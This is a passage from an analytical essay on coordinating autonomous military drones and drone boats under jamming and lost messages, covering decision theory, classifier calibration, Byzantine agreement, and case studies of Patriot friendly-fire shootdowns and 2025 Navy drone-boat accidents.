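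A small example shows how fast the number of policies grows. Suppose a drone chooses among three actions at each of ten steps, and its camera gives one of two results between steps. The drone may face 1,023 different histories, so it has 3¹⁰²³ possible policies, or about 10⁴⁸⁸. Two such drones have about 10⁹⁷⁶ joint policies. Adding an eleventh step roughly squares these numbers, so a faster computer will not help much.

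The theorem concerns the best possible plan in the worst case, so a planner should not expect a general method that finds it. A good plan for a particular search is not necessarily hard to find. Jamming makes planning harder as well as slowing the group down. If the drones could share everything they saw, instantly and without penalty, they would amount to a single agent with several cameras, and the easier single-agent methods would apply.

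Some decentralised problems are easier than the general case. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the difficulty falls to that of NP-complete problems when no member's actions affect another's movements or observations, and the members' combined observations reveal the full state of the world. These problems may still take exponential time. Drones searching separate quarters of the wood come close to meeting the first condition, but they do not meet the second while the launcher is hidden. Whether the first condition alone makes the problem easier was still an open question when the paper appeared.

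### Conventions agreed before take-off

Since designers cannot usually compute the best plan, they use simpler methods. The simplest is to settle as much as possible before take-off, while the drones can still communicate reliably. Halpern and Moses's theorem is compatible with this. Instructions that every member carries from the start can be common knowledge, and so can the time if the members share a clock. Two drones with the instruction "go in from opposite sides at 12:10" can therefore go in together even under total jamming, unlike the generals, who begin without a plan.

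A convention works only if the planner knew enough in advance and the clocks agree. The drones over the wood take off without the launcher's location, so they can carry at most a rule such as "go in at the next full ten minutes after the report", and the report may not arrive. Drones from different makers may also carry conflicting rules.

The generals' problem returns when the convention allows exceptions. Suppose the drones go in at 12:10 unless A calls it off, A has reason to do so on 5 per cent of missions, and its single message fails 20 per cent of the time. B then goes in alone on 1 per cent of missions, compared with 20 per cent when the drones relied on a single order to start. With the convention, the drones depend on communication only in unusual cases. This is a large gain as long as those cases stay rare, but that is less likely when an enemy is trying to cause them.

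### Joint intentions and the helicopters that waited

In the 1990s, Milind Tambe's research group at the University of Southern California built software pilots for a military training simulator. A company of up to eight simulated attack helicopters had to fly to a holding point, send scouts ahead, attack and return. The programmers wrote specific rules for coordination, such as "after scouting, tell those waiting behind". This worked with two or three helicopters. With more helicopters and more complex missions, it failed in ways that Tambe, in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, lists:

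- The only scout crashed into a hillside, and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its report.
- Every helicopter except a scout crashed or was shot down. The scout surveyed the battle position anyway and then waited for a company that no longer existed.
- The commander broke off the fight and flew home alone, leaving the others at the battle position.
- One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle on the route but did not tell the others, who planned a needless detour around it.
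- Two companies shared a radio channel by accident. Interference wiped out a commander's first message, and that company never started.

Programmers could write a new rule for each failure only after seeing it. Tambe instead gave the pilots a general model of teamwork called STEAM, based on Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's theory of joint intentions. In this theory, team members who jointly intend to do something mutually believe that it is not yet done, that they all want it done, and that each will keep to the goal until they mutually believe it is achieved, impossible or irrelevant. A member who privately discovers that one of these conditions holds must therefore try to make this known to the rest of the team, so the commander cannot fly home without trying to tell the other pilots.

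To start a joint task in STEAM, the leader broadcasts a request and the other members broadcast confirmations in turn. Each member waits until everyone has confirmed, and the leader repeats the request if replies do not arrive in time. STEAM also records how a task depends on its members' roles. Scouting, for example, needs both scouts and a company to follow them, so if the scouts crash, the company can conclude that the task has failed and look for a replacement or go home. In benchmark runs, STEAM avoided almost all the earlier failures.

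Constant broadcasting is costly and can reveal a team's position, so STEAM includes a rule for when to speak. A member sends a message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that the others do not already know the fact, C_mt is the penalty for acting apart because of it, and C_c is the cost of sending. STEAM used rough values of low, medium and high. Teams that announced everything sent 10 to 20 times as many messages as teams that followed the rule, without doing the mission any better. A team that spoke only when the penalty was high got stuck on the way to the battle position.

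The rule assumes that messages arrive. If a share p of them is lost, sending one prevents only part of the expected penalty, and the condition becomes τ × (1 − p) × C_mt > C_c. Suppose τ is 0.2, the penalty C_mt is 50 and C_c is 4. The drone should send the message over a perfect link, where it is worth 10, but stay silent if 70 per cent of messages are lost, because it is then worth only 3.

Lost messages also disrupt the exchange that starts a joint task. In a team of four drones, one drone's request has to reach the other three, and each of those three has to send a confirmation to every other drone, for a total of 12 deliveries. If each delivery succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all 12 succeed is 0.8¹², or 7 per cent. Sending every message three times raises this to 91 per cent, but a long burst of jamming would still stop the team from starting.

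Mutual belief has the same endless structure as common knowledge, so STEAM has the same problem as the generals. Tambe acknowledges this and leaves unreliable channels to future work. The software pilots in the simulator could tell when a helicopter had been destroyed, but when the drone in the north-east quarter of the wood goes silent, the other drones cannot tell whether it has crashed or only lost its radio.

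### Auctions and shared calculations

Joint intentions help a team start and end tasks together, but do not determine the best way to divide the work. A team can divide it through an auction without an auctioneer. In the consensus-based bundle algorithm, each drone first makes an ordered list of the patches it wants to search, repeatedly adding the patch that best fits its route. The drones make their lists independently, so the lists overlap. They then exchange bids. The highest bid wins each patch, and a drone that loses one also drops the later patches on its list, because it had valued those assuming it would visit the lost patch first. The two phases repeat until no patch has two owners.

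The algorithm can still find a solution when members have different pictures of the situation, according to *Consensus Based Task Allocation for Angles-Only Local Catalog Maintenance of Satellite Systems* (2026). The drones have to agree on who made the best bid, but not on why it was best, which is an advantage when battlefield information is uncertain. But the bids still have to arrive, and sending them may crowd the radio channel. In *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication*, Sao, Ho and colleagues (2025) cut the number of messages by up to 52 per cent by having members communicate only when triggered by an event.

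Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, measured how well such methods work when messages are lost. In one test, four simulated robots had to divide ten known targets among themselves before moving. In all 100 attempts with perfect links, a version of the bundle algorithm assigned each target to exactly one robot, and in 98 the plan then stayed unchanged. When half the messages were lost, it produced such a plan in 35 attempts, and the plan stayed unchanged in 9.

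Two other methods succeeded in all 100 attempts at the same loss rate. In one, each robot predicts its teammates' choices as well as making its own. In the other, every robot calculates the entire assignment and carries out its own part. The second method sends no allocation messages, so message loss cannot affect it. The shared calculation acts as a convention, but it depends on every robot starting with the same information. The test ensured this by giving all the robots the same targets and starting positions. Over the wood, one drone may have seen the launcher when another has not, and their calculations would then give different answers.

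Lott and Honary also let the robots move and replan, with a mission ending once the team had visited every target. Lost messages then did less damage. With the best method, the longest distance that any robot travelled rose by only 11 per cent when 40 per cent of messages were lost. Robots sometimes visited a target that a teammate had already covered, which wasted time but did not ruin the mission. The simulation made the task easier for the robots in some respects, because it had no enemy and messages that prevented collisions always got through.

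Settings that work well with perfect communication can work badly when messages are lost. In *Bundle Length Tradeoffs in Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communications* (2026), robots using the bundle algorithm travelled the least in total when they planned 12 targets ahead with perfect communication, but only two ahead when messages were lost. Keeping the longer plans despite the losses increased total travel by about 14 per cent. A group tuned on a test range without interference may therefore be badly tuned for jamming.

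### Learned teamwork

Designers can also let the members learn to cooperate. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, simulated agents repeat practice missions, and training adjusts their policies towards actions that earned higher rewards. The agents can practise with missing messages, so designers don't have to write a rule for each missing message. The approach assumes that the practice missions resemble the real one. In a review of such methods for military use, Asher, Basak and colleagues (2022) at the US Army Research Laboratory warned that learned policies did not carry over to different goals, altered capabilities or a changed team.

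One technique is to replace missing messages with predictions. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, trained a predictor to estimate what an agent's teammates would have reported, with emphasis on the moments that mattered most for the reward. In simulated tasks with heavy message loss, average reward was over 20 per cent higher than with a standard predictor and varied 65 per cent less. However, the policy receives each prediction as if it were a real observation, and nothing indicates that the link has failed. This is reasonable while teammates behave as they did in training, but it could be dangerous when one of them has crashed.

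*EgoSwarm* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took a more cautious approach with real robots that handle objects together. Each robot gives less weight to messages that are old or came over a poor link, and ignores those that are too old. The robots learned partly from over 50 hours of recordings of people working together, and training included simulated message loss. They succeeded in 72 per cent of trials on average, which is impressive for decentralised robots but far below the 95 missions in 100 required of the ten drones.

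Two experiments from 2026 varied the rate of message loss. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), four simulated agents had to move without colliding while losing up to 95 per cent of their messages. The success rate declined smoothly as loss increased, although the agents had never trained with missing messages. In the example with 95 per cent loss, only one agent finished. The success rate is an average over individual agents, so it can overstate how often the whole group succeeds. If four agents each succeed 90 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four succeed only 66 per cent of the time.

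*UC-PSRO* (2026) tested simulated swarms on a mission against an opposing force. The most robust learned policy, which was trained with message loss, succeeded in 62 per cent of missions when three quarters of the messages were lost, but in only 35 per cent when communication was perfect. Training may have taught the swarm members to rely on their own observations, so that messages became a distraction. A simple program given the objective's location steered straight towards it and succeeded almost every time, though it lost more of the swarm. The mission therefore seems to have needed little coordination, so success at it is weak evidence that the learned swarm could coordinate.

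Asher and colleagues warned that researchers often say agents coordinate when they mean only that the group did well. A better test measures whether each agent's actions depend on the others'. A buyer could test this by replacing one drone with another that behaves differently and checking whether the rest adjust.

### How much coordination a task needs

The right method depends on what the members have to agree on and what happens when a message fails.

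| Task | What members must agree on during the flight | Effect of a lost message | Suitable method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching areas fixed before take-off | Nothing | None, but nobody covers for a drone that crashes | Convention |
| Searching areas that change hands in flight | Who has which patch | Some patches searched twice or missed | Auction or shared calculation |
| Handing over a moving target | Who is watching it now | Two drones watch, or none does | Request and confirmation |
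| Watching from two sides | Positions, and arrival within a minute or so | A one-sided view until the second drone arrives | Repeated messages and an agreed time |
| Acting at the same moment, when acting alone does harm | The moment, and that both will act | One acts alone, or neither acts | Agreed time, or repeated orders with acknowledgements |

For most of these tasks, a designer can choose which mistake a lost message causes. In a handover, the first drone can keep watching until it hears that the second has taken over. If the confirmation is lost, two drones watch the launcher for a while, which wastes battery but does not lose the target. In a search, a drone that is unsure whether a teammate has covered a patch can search it again.

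When two drones must act at the same time, they have no similarly harmless way to fail. Sending extra copies of the order makes it less likely that one drone goes in alone when messages are lost at random, but it does not help when a jammer blocks the whole link. Waiting for an acknowledgement helps against jamming, but only because both drones stay away, so an enemy who knows the rule can protect the launcher by jamming the link. It may be better to change the task so that the drones do not have to agree on an exact moment. If they can watch from too high for the crew to hear them, one can arrive several minutes before the other without prompting the crew to move the launcher.

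## Agreeing on what is out there

Two drones can reach the same target and disagree about what it is. Identification means deciding whether a detected object is enemy, friendly, civilian or unknown. Josh Wallin's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, describes a hypothetical failure during a war in eastern Europe in 2035. A surveillance drone at 5,000 metres spots what looks like a tank among trees. A nearby commander sends two loitering munitions, drones that can wait over an area before diving onto a target, because one might not be enough to disable the tank. The munitions come from different manufacturers, and as they approach, one classifies the vehicle as an enemy tank while the other is equally confident that it is a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming has cut off the humans who could resolve the disagreement, the batteries are running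 low, and the vehicle is about to move.

Wallin points out that the munitions could be in this position even if they could still communicate. Each would then have the other's conclusion, but they would still need a rule for what to do about it.

### Four rules and their errors

Wallin considers three answers. The munitions could trust the surveillance drone, which may have the best sensors. They could call off the attack if any drone doubts that the vehicle is an enemy. Or each munition could act on its own judgement. A majority vote is another option.

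To compare these rules, suppose the surveillance drone and both munitions examine the same 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are enemy. The surveillance drone is right about 95 per cent of the vehicles, and each munition is right about 90 per cent. The third column assumes that the three make errors independently. The last column assumes that both munitions are wrong whenever the surveillance drone is wrong, perhaps because all three were trained on the same pictures.

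| Rule | Enemies missed, out of 100 | Others attacked, out of 900 | Others attacked if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the surveillance drone | 5 | 45 | 45 |
| Majority of the three | 2 | 17 | 47 |
| Attack only if all three agree | 23 | Fewer than 1 | 45 |
| Each munition decides for itself | 1 | 171 | 133 |

If errors are independent, requiring every munition to agree almost eliminates wrongful attacks, but the group misses nearly a quarter of the enemy vehicles. Larger groups miss more. Ten munitions that are each right 90 per cent of the time would all recognise a real tank only 35 per cent of the time. An enemy who knows the rule also needs to confuse only one munition, for example by painting friendly markings on one side of the tank.

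If the drones make the same perception errors (a common-cause failure), they wrongly attack 45 vehicles under the unanimity rule, as many as if they trusted the surveillance drone alone.

In Wallin's scenario, trusting the surveillance drone or taking a majority vote leads to an attack, while requiring agreement prevents it. If each munition decides for itself, only one attacks, and it may fail to disable a real tank or may kill friendly soldiers. Letting each munition decide results in the fewest missed enemies in the table, but it is a poor choice for a commander who needs two hits.

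### What a second report is worth

The reliability of an enemy report depends partly on how common enemies are. Suppose one object in ten is an enemy, and a classifier is right 90 per cent of the time about both enemies and non-enemies. Among 1,000 objects, it correctly labels 90 of the 100 enemies but also labels 90 of the 900 non-enemies as enemies, so only half of its enemy reports are right.

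A second classifier with independent errors would confirm 81 of those 90 enemies and wrongly confirm 9 of the 90 others. An object that both classifiers report as an enemy therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being one. But if the second classifier always errs when the first does, it confirms all 180 objects, and the chance is still 50 per cent. If it repeats half of the first one's errors, the chance is 65 per cent.

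Bayes' theorem gives the same results in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before × P(report | enemy) / P(report | not enemy).

The odds start at 1 to 9. Each independent positive report multiplies them by 0.9/0.1, or 9, so one report makes them even and two make them 9 to 1. An independent negative report divides them by 9. When two equally good classifiers disagree, their reports cancel out and the odds return to 1 to 9.

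This happens to Wallin's two munitions, so only the surveillance drone's report still counts. With the table's figures, that report multiplies the odds that the vehicle is an enemy by 0.95/0.05, or 19, which brings the probability to 19/28, or 68 per cent. The majority rule would lead to an attack despite a nearly one-in-three chance that the vehicle is not an enemy.

The starting odds matter as much as the classifier's accuracy. If half the vehicles in the area were enemy, a single positive report from a classifier that is 90 per cent accurate would mean a 90 per cent chance that the vehicle is enemy, rather than 50. But the drones have only an estimate of those odds made before take-off, which will be wrong if a friendly column has since moved into the area.

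### Counting the same report twice

The calculation also goes wrong if the drones count the same report more than once. Suppose drone A sees an object and a positive report from its classifier raises its estimate from 10 to 50 per cent. A sends this estimate to B, which has not seen the object and adopts A's figure. B then broadcasts its estimate of 50 per cent. If A treats that as an independent report, its estimate rises to 90 per cent. If A sends B the new figure and B treats it as independent of its earlier estimate, B arrives at 99 per cent, even though the only evidence is still A's first sighting.

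Something similar could happen in Wallin's scenario if a munition sent to attack a tank starts from the surveillance drone's report when it classifies the vehicle. The munition's report of "enemy" would then include the drone's evidence, and a majority vote would count it twice.

The most direct remedy is for drones to share observations rather than conclusions, and to label each observation with the time and the drone that made it. A drone can then discard any observation it has already used. This works well if the labels stay attached as observations are passed on, but it takes more radio capacity, and systems from different makers may transmit only a final classification.

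When members cannot trace where an estimate came from, they can combine estimates conservatively. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced the best-known method, covariance intersection, in 1997. It applies to quantities such as position. Each drone sends an estimate x and a covariance matrix P, which describes how large the error is likely to be in each direction. If the errors were independent, the drones could add up their information:

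P⁻¹ = P_A⁻¹ + P_B⁻¹.

Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

P⁻¹ = wP_A⁻¹ + (1 − w)P_B⁻¹,

x = P(wP_A⁻¹x_A + (1 − w)P_B⁻¹x_B).

The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and the drones choose it to make the combined estimate as precise as possible. If neither input understates its error, the combined estimate won't either, however strongly the errors of the two inputs are correlated.

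Suppose two drones each locate the launcher with a standard error of 20 metres in every direction. The independence formula gives a combined error of 14 metres, which is too small if both estimates came from one sighting. Covariance intersection leaves the error at 20 metres, but it can reduce the error when each drone is more precise in a different direction. If A's error is 10 metres east to west and 40 metres north to south, and B's is the reverse, covariance intersection gives 14 metres in both directions, compared with 10 metres if the errors were independent.

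A similar method for probabilities raises each report's multiplier to a power, with the powers adding up to one. Two positive reports then multiply the odds by 9^w × 9^(1−w), which is still 9, so the estimate stays at 50 per cent. This is correct if the second report repeats the first. If the reports are independent, the group discards evidence that should have raised its estimate to 90 per cent. The conservative method therefore suits decisions where overconfidence is more dangerous than delay.

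### Confidence in unfamiliar conditions

All these methods depend on each drone reporting its uncertainty correctly. *Uncertainty Quantification*, Reed's 2023 article in a US Air Force journal, proposes that every piece of military data carry a figure for its uncertainty, and that commanders set the certainty a machine needs for each type of action. In one example, software may update a catalogue automatically if it is more than 95 per cent certain which satellite it has detected. If it is between 75 and 95 per cent certain, it must look for a match in signals intelligence or refer the case to a human. The scheme is sensible as long as software that reports 95 per cent certainty is right about 95 per cent of the time.

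Software that meets this condition is calibrated. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a detector whose predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time, and warns that calibration often breaks down when conditions differ from training. A common measure is expected calibration error. Engineers sort N predictions into bands by stated confidence and calculate

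ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in band b − average confidence in band b|,

where n_b is the number of predictions in band b. Zero is perfect.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy and calibration of 16 image models on satellite and aerial pictures. On clear images, average accuracy was 84 per cent, with a calibration error of about 0.04. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, accuracy fell to 34 per cent, and the calibration error of all but one model exceeded 0.2. At the most severe setting, accuracy was 15 per cent and calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Nearly all the models became overconfident. Motion blur degraded the results much less.

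The fall in accuracy is unsurprising, because the simulated cloud eventually covered the whole image. It is more worrying that the models' confidence did not fall with it. Letting a model abstain when its confidence is low could not screen out answers that were confidently wrong. Adjusting the models' confidence on clear images beforehand did not solve the problem, nor did averaging five classifiers. A third method roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Buyers cannot simply choose the model that is best calibrated in good weather, because calibration rankings on clear images barely predicted those under cloud.

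These models classified scenes such as types of land use. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested the recognition of 40 civilian vehicle models in radar images. A network trained on images from two simple landscapes was right 96.8 per cent of the time on other images from the same landscapes, but only 22.8 per cent of the time in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Shaya also trained a network on images with the vehicles blanked out. It learned to recognise the ground around each vehicle, and still named the right vehicle 75.6 per cent of the time in the familiar landscapes, but only 6.9 per cent of the time in the new ones.

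Telling 40 vehicles apart is harder than telling a launcher from a lorry, and Shaya measured accuracy, not calibration. But a drone that still uses its old accuracy figure in a new landscape will give its reports too much weight. Suppose each classifier in the Bayesian example is actually right only 70 per cent of the time. After two independent positive reports, the chance of an enemy is then 38 per cent, but the drones still calculate 90 per cent.

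Shaya also found that when most vehicle types had training images from the angle being tested and a few did not, the network assigned most images of those few to types it had been trained on from that angle. A friendly vehicle that is poorly represented in the training library, such as an allied army's new personnel carrier, might therefore be classified as an enemy vehicle when the correct answer is "unknown".

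Camouflage causes similar trouble. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) found that detectors trained on uncamouflaged military vehicles did substantially worse on real pictures of vehicles under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers. The vehicles were usually still easy to see, but their types were hard to tell apart. Adding training pictures with AI-generated camouflage raised the detector's score by 20.1 points out of 100 for foliage and 14.4 for netting. Multi-spectral covers were harder, with a gain of 4.4 points after the researchers tuned the image editor on real examples. These gains are useful, but the method is limited to kinds of camouflage that someone has already thought of.

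In tests on driving images, *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) found that detectors from the widely used YOLO family kept a low calibration error in bad weather. Another detector's error rose from 0.44 in clear weather to 0.58 at night. Buyers can therefore look for models that stay calibrated, but they have to test them in the conditions where they will operate.

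### Liars and captured members

An enemy who captures a drone, or plants malware on it, can make it send false reports that still appear perfectly calibrated. The drone can also send different reports to different members of the group. Computer scientists call a member Byzantine if it may behave in any way. In 1980 Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that without signed messages, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to be sure of agreement when up to f of them are Byzantine.

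Three drones are too few to agree reliably if one of them may send false reports. Suppose A reports "enemy" to both B and C, but C falsely tells B that A reported "friend". B would receive the same messages if A had reported "enemy" to B and "friend" to C, and C had passed on A's report accurately. B therefore cannot tell whether A or C sent the false report, or which report to accept.

A fourth drone, D, solves the problem. If C lies, B can outvote it with A's report and D's honest copy of that report. If A lies by sending out different reports, B, C and D tell one another what they received. All three then have the same set of reports and reach the same majority, or use an agreed default if there is no majority.

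By this formula, a group of ten drones can tolerate three members that send false reports. If the group loses four drones, the remaining six can tolerate only one. The requirement for the ten drones over the wood, which allowed for the loss of any four, would therefore need a separate line stating how many members sending false reports the group must tolerate.

Digital signatures relax the bound, because C can no longer alter A's report without B noticing. But a captured drone may still hold its key and could use it to sign false reports. The guarantees also hold only if messages between honest members arrive within a known time, which a jammer can prevent. An enemy who can take over one drone may also be able to take over more than f drones that run the same software.

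Even when the protocol works, it guarantees only that honest members accept the same reports. Ten honest drones that photograph an inflatable decoy launcher can all agree that it is real. Radar or a thermal camera might expose the decoy, unless the enemy built it to fool those sensors too.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen, although no enemy had captured or deceived the batteries. The Patriot is a surface-to-air missile system whose computer classifies objects on radar and can either recommend an engagement or carry one out.

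In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radar) heading straight for the battery. The Patriot crew fired, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry's findings.

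The computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an identification signal. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered those available anywhere in the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

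Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a system in which a radar sends a query and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. Both of the Tornado's ways of identifying itself failed. An encrypted reply would have prevented the engagement, but the encrypted transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded the codes needed to check for it. The battery received no reply and counted this as evidence that the Tornado was a missile.

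The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. It also suggested that the poor connection might have made it harder to obtain the unencrypted codes.

The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused on reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system, not on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had followed the existing rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Government Executive's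 *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) describes an Army briefing which acknowledged that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft.

The second shootdown shows how agreement can mislead. On 2 April, two American F/A-18s were returning to their carrier when a Patriot battery mistook one for an Iraqi missile and reported it to a command centre, which also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to Central Command's summary, quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). The command centre ordered two missiles fired, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In the Bayesian example, a second report raises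 the chance of an enemy from 50 to 90 per cent only if its errors are independent. Two batteries with the same kind of radar and software, watching the same aircraft, were unlikely to make independent errors.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives a different account. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, writes that electromagnetic interference created a false missile track. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. A battalion officer, intending only to prepare, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile with its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

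The accounts differ on whether the radars misidentified a real aircraft or tracked something that did not exist, and on whether the order was to fire or to get ready. Central Command's public summary does not settle either question. It also states that soldiers broke standard launch procedures but does not explain how, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed the Patriot's record across the whole war and found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Links between the Patriot and other air defence systems were too weak to maintain a shared picture of the sky, and a battery could be "very much alone". The board also thought that the Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than the war they were fighting.

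During the war, Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so two of their eleven targets were friendly. Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, which works out to roughly one shootdown for every 20,000 sorties. Even at that low rate, friendly aircraft made up a substantial share of the targets because they were so much more common than enemy missiles.

A similar failure happened in December 2024, when the American cruiser *Gettysburg* mistook two Navy F/A-18s over the Red Sea for anti-ship missiles, shot one down and narrowly missed the other. The two men in the downed aircraft ejected safely. The ship's data link and IFF had been failing intermittently, and the sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

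After the Tornado inquiry, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft complete a live IFF check with a control authority after take-off. Drones could query one another in the same way throughout a mission. If a drone stops receiving replies from group members known to be nearby, it should check its own equipment for a fault before treating an aircraft's silence as a sign of an enemy.

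## How sound machines fail together

Machines that agree on what is around them can still get in one another's way. Suppose two patrol boats come from different makers. Boat A stops if it loses contact with its operator, and its designers assume that other boats will steer around it. Boat B avoids any boat that announces its position by radio, and its designers assume that every boat does so. Both boats work as designed in trials. Then a jammer cuts A's link. A stops and can no longer announce its position, so B runs into it.

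Neither boat has a fault. Each meets its requirements if its neighbours behave as its designers assumed, but each behaves in a way the other's designers did not allow for. Testing the boats separately will not expose the problem if the testers make the same assumptions.

The collision is an example of emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions within the group and is not specified in any single member. Emergent behaviour can also be useful, as when Bjerknes and Winfield's wheeled robots found their beacon. The two boats lack interoperability, the ability of separately built systems to act together, and they could still collide even if they shared a radio and a message format.

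The Department of Defense guidebook on testing autonomous systems lists integration and interoperability (section 4.2.13) as a separate challenge from test coverage and opaque software. The separation makes sense because a group of machines can be in far more combinations of modes than its members have modes. Suppose a force buys five designs of boat, each with six modes: transit, search, follow, hold, return and stop. Testers can check the 30 modes one at a time, but when one boat of each design goes to sea, the group can be in any of 6⁵, or 7,776, combinations. The guidebook also says that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to the designer, developer and tester. If the boats come from several makers, it may be unclear who should check how they interact.

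### Three incidents with drone boats

In three consecutive months of 2025, US Navy tests of drone boats went wrong. In May the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when they rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). The drifting boats were a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise, and personnel towed them ashore overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software made by Anduril. In a follow-up report, four sailors complained of safety violations and of misguidance by the company. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless the software configuration was corrected and vetted immediately. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

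Anduril replied that a software fault had forced crews to tow several boats ashore and that testing resumed after a fix, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company argued that large integration events are the right place for such problems to appear because they bring together systems built on different assumptions. That is a fair defence of holding the exercise, but it does not answer the sailors' complaint about the company's conduct. This was a common-cause failure, although neither account identifies the fault and it is unclear how many of the 30 boats "several" covers.

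The next accident happened on 23 June in Channel Islands Harbor, California. Support boats were towing drone boats out to sea when one of the drones accelerated, capsized the boat towing it and threw the captain into the water. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy said the drone had received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction.

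Katrina Manson's *Project Maven* (2026) gives a fuller account. The drone was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat made by BlackSea Technologies, and it ran autonomy software from the defence contractor L3Harris. Its engine was in neutral and its autonomous mode was off. An operator on the dock accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock meant to keep it that way. In autonomous mode, the boat had to stay 80 metres from every other object, including the towboat it was roped to. It sped away, slowed, and swung from side to side until the towboat capsized. Then it turned back towards the towboat at speed. The captain of another towboat steered between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat picked him up. The episode took three minutes.

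Disabling the lock would have permitted autonomous mode, but it does not explain what switched that mode on. Manson also writes that it remains unclear why the drone turned back. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company, and that its software had proved able to control a mix of craft from different manufacturers.

In July a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second drone boat hit the first one's starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) identified the boats by sight. The stationary one appeared to be a Corsair, made by BlackSea's rival Saronic, and the moving one a GARC.

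One anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error caused both the June and July accidents. These included communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment. It remains unconfirmed why the Corsair stopped, whether a person or software was steering the GARC, and whether the GARC's sensors detected the boat ahead.

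After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired technology for the tests, paused a contract with L3Harris worth nearly $20 million, two people told Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind the "safety, integrity and capability" of its product. The pause is weak evidence that L3Harris's software caused the collision, since Reuters does not report which software either boat was running.

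### When stopping is dangerous

If the software on a boat operating alone cannot interpret its instructions, stopping is a reasonable fallback, because the boat is usually less dangerous at rest than under way and someone can fetch it. But in a group, a stopped boat becomes an obstacle for the next one. BlackSea gives the GARC's speed as 22 knots, according to Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026). If boats report their positions every ten seconds, a GARC at that speed could travel 113 metres before it receives a report that the boat ahead has stopped.

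Under the international collision regulations of 1972, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights at night or two black balls by day, and other powered vessels must keep out of its way. But the GARC and the Corsair are both shorter than 12 metres, so they need not show these signals. A person at the helm of another vessel would probably notice a drifting boat anyway. Software would need either a sensor that can recognise a drifting boat or a message from the boat itself, and whatever stopped the boat may also have disabled its radio.

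The boats in May were programmed to idle automatically, while the Corsair may have broken down. In either case, the boat behind needs to avoid the stopped one. A maker who tests only whether its own boat stops safely hasn't tested whether it can avoid another boat that has stopped.

### What the Navy changed

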